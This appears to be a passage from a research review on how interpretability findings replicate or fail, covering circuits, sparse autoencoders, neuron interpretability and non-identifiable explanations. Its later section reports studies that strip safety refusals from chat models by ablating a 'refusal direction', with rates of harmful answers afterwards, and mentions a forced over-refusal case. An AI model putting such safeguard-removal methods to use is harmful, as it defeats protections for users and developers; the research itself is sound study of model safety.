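In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors this way, so they propose that each neuron instead responds to a set of answers close together on its own circle, and that the network picks the answer these sets have in common.

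Their theory predicts how many circles a network needs. Suppose it uses $m$ random frequencies. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every other answer by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, six frequencies are enough. A modulus ten times as large needs only eight. In trained networks of both kinds, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

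This is good evidence that the networks have something in common, though clock and pizza networks compute their activations differently. Whether they use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm.

### Combining permutations

Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition, as Chughtai, Chan and Nanda noted in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They looked for a more general algorithm in networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and doing one after another always gives a third. It is possible to represent each permutation $g$ by a matrix $\rho(g)$ so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations:

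$$\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$$

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent the inputs $a$ and $b$ as matrices, multiply them, and score each possible answer $c$ by the sum of the diagonal entries of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$, which is largest when $c = ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so multiplying them adds their angles. Networks trained with different seeds used different sets of matrices, so even in the original study only the general algorithm was universal.

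Dashiell Stander and others then studied networks trained on the same task and described a different method, based on sets of permutations called cosets. Suppose $b$ moves the first object to third place, and $a$ moves whatever is in third place to fifth. The combined permutation must then move the first object to fifth place, which only 24 of the 120 permutations do. A few more facts like this leave only one possible answer, so the network doesn't have to multiply matrices. McCracken and colleagues say this result refutes the claim that matrix multiplication is universal.

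Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue for better auditing. Wilson Wu and others later found further structure in the networks and combined parts of both accounts. They also put their explanation to an unusually strict test by turning it into a proof about the network's accuracy that takes less computation than checking every pair of inputs. For 45% of the networks they trained on permutations of five objects, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

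The other 55% may still work the same way, because a proof can fail when its estimates are too loose. But the result shows that both earlier accounts were incomplete, even for a network with one hidden layer and a task that mathematicians fully understand.

### Other text and other language models

The easiest way to replicate a finding about a trained language model is to keep the model and change the text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and others looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. A neuron's top sentences often shared an obvious theme within one dataset but could share a quite different theme in another.

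Suppose a neuron is active on both song lyrics and legal disclaimers. A researcher studies it using a collection of forum posts that contains plenty of lyrics but hardly any disclaimers. After reading the 20 posts that activate it most, the researcher will call it a lyrics neuron. Another researcher, working with company reports, will call it a disclaimer neuron. Both describe their examples correctly but mistake part of the neuron's behaviour for all of it. Bolukbasi and others also found this effect for directions that combine several neurons. They attributed it partly to the narrow range of sentences in common datasets.

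A finding about induction heads changed more when researchers tested other models and used another measure. Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic proposed in 2022 that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn from its prompt. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure improved abruptly early in training, around when induction heads formed. Ablations supported a causal link in small models without MLPs, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational, as the original paper acknowledged.

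In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models. Function-vector heads carry a summary of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as translating words into French. Ablating them harmed learning from examples more than ablating induction heads did, especially in larger models. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so induction may still help models develop function-vector heads.

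The two studies measured somewhat different abilities. Induction can help a model predict the 500th token when a name has come up before, but translating a new word requires more than copying. The 2025 result therefore narrows the claim about induction heads, mostly by showing that "in-context learning" covers abilities that depend on different heads.

Daniel Tan and others reported in 2024 that, even within one model, the same steering vector could work well on some prompts and have the opposite of the intended effect on others. For some concepts, the effect was reversed on nearly half the prompts. An average can easily hide this. If a vector raises the score for the desired answer by 3 on two thirds of prompts and lowers it by 3 on the rest, the average effect is still an increase of 1.

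Some of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was option A or option B. The steering vectors often still worked when prompts were reworded, but for several concepts they did not. Lan and colleagues list this among the pitfalls of steering and recommend testing on varied benchmarks.

### The same dictionary twice

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add another source of variation because they are trained from random starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations with different seeds. In one comparison, between SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than the older ReLU SAEs.

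An SAE can also miss features because it has seen too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens' worth of activations and compared them with versions trained on 500 million. They paired up the features of each small-data SAE with those of its large-data reference in two ways, by what activates a feature (the encoder) and by the direction it adds to the reconstruction (the decoder). In a strict match, both pairings choose the same partner and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

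| Tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The weaker criterion is too loose. In one pair with moderate similarity, the small-data feature seemed to respond to medical topics and the other feature to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both features responded to comparative words, such as those followed by "than".

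The usual evaluation scores showed little sign of this. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with 5 million tokens, and in one ReLU configuration the score for automatic labels rose only from 0.703 to 0.712 when the number of tokens increased from 5 million to 500 million. Choosing unusually varied activations for training improved the label scores in 79% of comparisons but worsened reconstruction. As in the tests on random networks, an SAE can score well without finding a particular set of features.

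Two SAEs may learn different features even with unlimited data. Ghosh and colleagues prove that their features converge under several conditions, including that the training objective has a single best dictionary. A match with the 500-million-token SAE shows that a feature is reproducible, but not that the language model uses it. In two of the three example pairs, the features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, SAEs with different seeds would probably overlap less than the table suggests.

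Low overlap may be less serious than it sounds, because two dictionaries can describe the same plane with different features. One could have separate directions for cats and dogs, while the other has one direction for pets and one for the difference between cats and dogs. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and others in which unstable features contributed little to reconstruction and clustered in small subspaces that reappeared across seeds. That would support the claim that SAEs find real structure, but it would not justify treating one SAE's features as the list of a model's concepts.

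Outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's best-known feature results on the original model, Claude 3 Sonnet, because its weights are private. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, a replication from January 2026, instead used public SAEs for Llama 3.1. The basic results carried over, in that the researchers could extract features and steer with them. But steering was sensitive to layer, intervention strength and context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. Since both the model and the SAEs were different, these results are weak evidence about how reliable the original features were, but better evidence about what other researchers can expect when they apply the method to an open model.

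### Neurons reconsidered

Neurons, unlike SAE features, do not depend on the seed of a second network, so they would be a more convenient unit if they were interpretable. For several years, most of the field thought they were not. The standard example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that was active for both cats and cars. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. When OpenAI tried to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, it found only about 1.7% interpretable by its most generous measure. SAEs became popular largely because of such results.

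In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons gave as sparse a description of a language model's computations as SAE features did. In October, Nick Cammarata made a much broader challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that the field, Cammarata included, misread the evidence. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked on both the original InceptionV1 studies and OpenAI's neuron descriptions.

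Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had several more specific neurons. These results count against the view that a shortage of neurons forces networks to mix unrelated concepts, since the smaller versions should then have had many such mixtures.

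The original architecture still produces messy late layers when Cammarata retrains it. The early observations were therefore correct for that network, and the dispute is over what causes the messiness and how far the observations generalise.

Cammarata counts positive and negative activations separately and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main function. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes many apparent mixtures to a neuron gradually extending its range. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

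Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The second problem is more serious, because a person can connect almost any two concepts with enough intermediate steps, and an observer who expects a connection will probably find one. The growth of the "iy" neuron during training is better evidence than a connection proposed afterwards. It would also help to have raters judge a mix of real and random pairs of meanings without knowing which were which.

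In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. They set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass, and loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant role in the model's computations, although Tigges and colleagues accept that some do mix concepts.

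AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron. Given these descriptions, another model identified with 95% accuracy which passages activate a neuron, but the test was easy because the other passages were random text. OpenAI's descriptions from 2023 had looked better than they were for a similar reason. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, where 100% is the most that such a replacement could repair.

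All of these sparsity results came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the ablation on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

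The model that Tigges and colleagues studied also has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, the proportion of neurons kept under the original rule rose from about 8% to 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced it to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model assigns tokens to experts. According to the post, this may not apply to the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

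These results limit the sparsity claim more than the claim about meaning, despite the post's title. A prediction that needs 286,000 neurons is hard for a person to follow even if each neuron has one clear meaning, and a model that uses very few neurons could still have several unrelated meanings for each. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% estimate directly.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, reports a different kind of test that examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John" to the output. Its automatic description,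 which was based on its inputs, did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This does not rule out a neuron that adds one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another. They also found that changing a fact usually takes many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

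The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons need no training of their own, yet steering models with them worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

Reactions to Cammarata's essay came within weeks and were divided. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda, whose work on modular addition began this line of replications, found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Replying to both Goodfire publications in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expected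 some of the results to transfer to other models, but regretted that nobody could tell whether they apply to leading companies' private models.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Most of Cammarata's evidence is compatible with this, because a list of what each neuron responds to would not explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine to produce one word. Cammarata agrees that the importance of such combinations is still an open question.

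## Why several explanations can fit the same network

Two different circuits can both fit a network exactly, in which case more data will not show which is right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations fit only one value of it. Whether an interpretability finding is identifiable depends on the network, the explanations researchers consider, and the tests they run.

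### Two circuits for one logic gate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units copy it, so $A = X$ and $B = X$, and the output is $Y = A \text{ OR } B$. To test a circuit, a researcher sets every unit outside it to 0 and compares its output with the full network's:

| Circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
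|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, three circuits match the network perfectly, and repeating the test doesn't distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit makes the problem worse, because it rules out the complete description and leaves the other two tied. No rule that treats units A and B alike can break the tie, since swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Forcing one unit at a time to a chosen value shows which circuit is correct.

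Makou and colleagues explain that the direction of an intervention also matters. If $X$ is 1 and a researcher removes A's signal, B still produces the right output, so A looks irrelevant. If the researcher instead starts from a run with $X = 0$, restoring only A's signal or only B's recovers the output. With an AND gate, removing either signal breaks the output, but restoring just one does not repair it.

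### Exhaustive search in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such ambiguity in trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and an average of about 536 valid ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, for a total of roughly 45,500 explanations.

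An invented example shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. Two hidden units have the following activations, and the output is their sum minus 3:

| Inputs equal to 1 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| One | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If "on" means an activation above 1, unit 1 detects that at least one input is 1, unit 2 detects that they are not both 1, and the output is on when both units are. If "on" means above 2.5, unit 1 detects that both inputs are 1, unit 2 detects that neither is, and the output is on when both units are off. Both accounts give the same output for every input, but they differ on what each unit detects.

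Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's internal variables. They required interventions on the network to have the same effects as interventions on the algorithm. Even counting only minimal mappings, 159 passed this stricter test perfectly. More than one algorithm fitted the network, and the same algorithm could fit in several places. The figures 159 and 45,500 count different things, so their ratio does not show how many explanations the stricter test removes.

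*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* tested whether training could prevent several circuits from explaining the same network, using small networks and logic tasks. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with unique circuits. Wider hidden layers and simpler tasks both led to significantly more equivalent circuits.

### Aligning almost any algorithm with almost any network

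The second approach of Méloux and colleagues relies on causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. For the sentence about Mary and John, a simple algorithm could have one internal variable that records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("Mary and John … Mary gave") or ABBA ("Mary and John … John gave"). A researcher can test it in four steps:

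1. Run the network on a base sentence and a source sentence, and save the activations $\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}}$ at one layer.
2. Apply an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that rewrites each list of activations as another list of the same length. Some entries of the new list stand for the order variable.
3. Copy those entries from the source list into the base list, and convert the result back into activations with $\phi^{-1}$.
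4. Finish the run, and check whether the network outputs the name that the algorithm gives after the same swap.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps that succeed. Distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and colleagues examined, trains $\phi$ to maximize this proportion. Researchers normally restrict $\phi$ to rotations, which are linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit. They proved that a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for its task under five assumptions:

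- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption lets the map identify the input from the activations. The map can then calculate the algorithm's variable itself and store it in one entry of the new list. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can send the mixed list to activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Because the map itself contains the algorithm, a perfect score does not show whether the network does too.

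The theorem does not cover random networks, which fail the fifth assumption, but Sutter and colleagues tested them experimentally. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and represented $\phi$ with a second neural network. At every size, they could align the ABAB/ABBA algorithm perfectly with a model that had random weights. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect accuracy at every checkpoint, including the first.

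The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one. On a task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, one of the three candidate algorithms stayed near chance (50%) with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. The learned map for names also had limits. It generalised to new sentences with familiar names but failed when tested on names absent from its training data.

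Limiting $\phi$ to linear functions removes the triviality. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training. But the maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

Limiting the search to linear maps also assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default for language models. But a linear search could miss a variable stored non-linearly, and a more flexible search could appear to find one even if it wasn't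 there.

Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a model in which one direction records the gender of a sentence's subject and an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the first has the value −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the second is −1 for any singular subject. The activations are then $(-3, -1)$ for "The man next to the counter" and $(3, -1)$ for the same phrase with "woman". Patching the woman's value along the direction halfway between the two adds 3 to both coordinates:

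$$(-3, -1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2)$$

The verb coordinate is now positive, so the model continues with "are". Gender doesn't determine the verb's form in English or in this model, but the patch makes it look as if it does. The example resembles the illusion that Makelov and colleagues found, but here the model normally uses the direction that changes the output, and the patch connects two different concepts.

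The researchers found such false features in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Their distinction between false and genuine features depends on whether two directions in a network are causally independent, which they concede is hard to define.

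### Four ways an explanation can fail

Non-identifiability is easy to confuse with other problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates them by treating an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that answers questions $q$ about the network, such as "What would the output be without this head?" Its error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer given by } e)\big]$$

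where $D$ measures the difference between the two answers, and the average is over the questions that the researcher chose. Four things can go wrong:

| Failure | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the seed, prompts or settings | A circuit search finds different edges on resampled prompts |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind has a large error | A single direction has to represent the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle |
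| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations share the lowest error | "A only" and "B only" both fit the OR network |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | Researchers measure one thing and draw a conclusion about another | An accurate grammar probe becomes evidence that the model uses grammar |

Larger samples and corrections for multiple tests reduce estimation error, and comparisons with random networks expose many mismatches. Neither makes a non-identifiable explanation unique.

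*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports two tests of the same 12 selected neurons in a small Qwen model that gave different results. Setting the neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons, so they could be helping it recall capitals, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

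Several explanations can fit the same network, a problem called non-identifiability, for two reasons. The first is underspecification, where the observations do not rule out enough explanations. For example, many different probes can fit the same labels. This mainly affects probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, and researchers usually address it by allowing fewer explanations, such as by using a smaller probe. The second is overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the same behavior. Simpler explanations do not help with this. More targeted interventions can, but in a large network researchers may not know which ones will separate the pathways.

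The division is not strict. Interchange interventions are a causal method, but they are uninformative if the alignment map is too flexible, and the remedy is to restrict the map. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that a model's outputs generally do not determine a unique steering vector, and finds that adding a perpendicular component to a vector hardly changes its effect. The paper lists remedies of both kinds, including assuming sparsity and testing the vector in several environments.

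### Does an explanation need to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation does not need to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it supports the predictions and interventions people need. Someone who only wants to predict $Y$ from $X$ in the OR network can use either small circuit, and arguing over which is the real one would be a waste of time.

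Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that researchers should find it. Their case is strongest when safety is at stake. Suppose $Y$ is a harmful action that either A or B can trigger. An engineer who trusts the explanation "A only" will disable A and expect the action to stop, but B will still trigger it. Trusting "B only" would lead to the same kind of failed repair, even though both small circuits predicted every ordinary output correctly.

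A pragmatist can answer that the engineer needed to know what would happen if A were disabled, so the explanation failed by pragmatic standards too. This brings the two sides closer, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar position. It rejects a single correct explanation for every purpose, but argues that once researchers have fixed the questions, there is an objective answer to which explanation answers them best. If several do equally well, researchers should report all of them.

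Researchers still disagree about how fully anyone can list the questions in advance. A claim that a model will behave safely after deployment covers inputs that nobody has tried, and explanations that match on every test can differ on those inputs. Knowing the actual mechanism would help with unforeseen questions, but realists who want to find it need evidence that rules out the alternatives, so they also face the identifiability problem.

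Some uses of interpretability findings may not require a named mechanism. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) study how to test whether two models share an interpretation without first stating what it is. Such a test could be enough to decide whether a finding about one model should apply to another.

### How often trained models are ambiguous

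*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a language model can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The proof assumes that the model behaves roughly linearly near a given input, so that each edge adds a fixed amount to the output. Different sets of edges can then have nearly the same total, just as 5 + 2 and 4 + 3 both equal 7. Sixty edges have about $10^{18}$ subsets, so many subsets will have nearly equal totals, and a small difference won't change the model's answer if that answer scores well above the alternatives. This existence proof does not show how common the problem is, or how well the assumption holds when researchers remove most of a network.

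Yavuz made one of the few direct measurements in pretrained models, following a Goodfire example in which removing 18 neurons made a model answer a Lion King riddle with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz gave smaller models similar two-step questions and copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step (like "Simba" in the riddle). For each question, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where copying all 12 changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for a Qwen model, 7 of 10 for a Llama model and 7 of 8 for a Gemma model.

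Such pairs existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred its original answer, but in only 4 of 13 where the preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs to be tested on new cases.

Separate subsets of neurons may each be able to change the answer because the neurons' effects mostly added up. If the right answer leads by 3 points and each of 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 1, any four neurons will change the answer, and the 12 can form three separate groups of four. If the lead is 8 points, it takes nine neurons, so any two groups of nine must overlap. On this reading, the subsets are interchangeable parts of one distributed effect rather than competing mechanisms. The circuits that Makou and colleagues found for common and rare words were also largely interchangeable, despite having different edges.

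It is unclear whether the results from small networks hold in large ones. Language models are much wider than the XOR networks, which should allow more equivalent circuits, but their more complex tasks should allow fewer. Language models are also too large to search exhaustively, because the number of subsets doubles with each added neuron. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons, but 40 neurons have about a trillion subsets.

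## Which features of the original claims went with fragility

To identify what made the revised claims fragile, we need to compare them with claims that lasted. For example, the lack of a causal test in most revised claims would be informative only if the claims that lasted usually had one. Two well-tested claims can serve for comparison. One is that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request, and the other is that a network trained on Othello moves represents the state of the board.

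### The refusal direction

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the mechanism in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the difference in means between activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They repeated this at every layer and several token positions, and used other prompts to choose the direction that controlled refusal best. They then ablated this direction, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, at every layer and token:

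$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and the ablation sharply reduced their refusals. Adding the direction at one layer increased refusals, and one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Most general test scores hardly changed, but scores on a test of truthfulness consistently fell. The effect on refusal varied by model and system prompt. On a standard benchmark, the ablated Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with its default system prompt, which contains safety instructions, and to 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 79.2% with its default system prompt and 74.8% without it.

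Arditi and colleagues described their paper as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to find the refusal direction. They also left open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as harm or danger.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions with gradient descent instead. A direction had to stop refusals when ablated, cause them when added, and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged when ablated. They found whole cones of such directions:

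$$\mathbf{r} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \mathbf{b}_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The vectors $\mathbf{b}_i$ are perpendicular to one another. Every tested model had cones of up to five dimensions, though more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

A cone of directions can come from a single mechanism. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's two coordinates add up to more than 1.5, and the activation is (1, 1). Removing either coordinate lowers the sum to 1 and stops the refusal. Removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) also stops it, because that leaves (0.16, −0.12). Every direction between the two axes works, even though the model relies only on the sum.

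Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of two perpendicular directions could still weaken the other in later layers, so they applied a stricter test and trained directions that did not affect each other in this way. Several of these still controlled refusal. In a small Gemma model, ablating at least four together worked better than ablating the original direction. This is better evidence for separate mechanisms, but the two coordinates in the example would also pass this kind of test. The training also used target answers generated with the original refusal direction, which may have limited how different the new directions could be.

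Results on other kinds of refusal limit the claim further. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of questions with missing information and requests beyond a model's abilities. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests similarly, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. But ablating the safety direction left refusal rates of about 0.3 to 0.5 in the categories unrelated to safety.

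Reblitz-Richardson (*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, 2026) removed refusal cleanly from two models but reduced it only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on moral judgements also fell, from 75% to 60.4%. Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction at a selected layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues ablated it at all layers, so the two results may not conflict.

There is also some evidence on what the direction means. A 2025 study described in *Minionese* (2026) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbreak could suppress a model's refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

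The central claim, that one direction is enough to control most safety refusals in many models, has held. Later work qualified the suggestions that there is only one such direction and that it covers every kind of refusal.

### The board in an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A disc flips when the opponent traps it in a line between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random games written as lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The error rate was still only 0.02% when they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, so the network had not simply memorised games.

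They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a flexible probe might compute the board itself. The random-network baseline makes it unlikely that the probe computed the whole board, but it could have computed part of it.

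Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used the board. They adjusted its activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the new board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, versus 2.68 without the adjustment. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

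The paper also concluded that the representation appeared "to be nonlinear in an essential way". Within a year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this was wrong. The network labels discs by whether they belong to the player about to move. Let $m$ be 1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Then

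$$\text{colour} = m \times t$$

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add $m$ and $t$ but cannot multiply them. When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg asked for "mine" or "yours" instead of a colour, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate. Adding these directions to the activations changed the predicted moves as well as the original intervention had, with 0.10 errors per position.

From about the middle of a game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Changing its internal representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions, so it may use the board alongside simpler shortcuts.

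Several later studies support the central finding. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, recreated the linear probes and interventions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites work that found a linear representation of the board in transformers with only one layer and one attention head. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found they learned similar board features. *MetaOthello* (2026) cites similar results for chess.

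The strongest criticism concerns the phrase "world model". Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, labelled each possible board 0 or 1 at random and fine-tuned networks on a few examples. If a network generalises by board, it should give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.708. On a second test, of whether it distinguished different boards, the trained network did worse than the untrained one, scoring 0.624 compared with 0.843.

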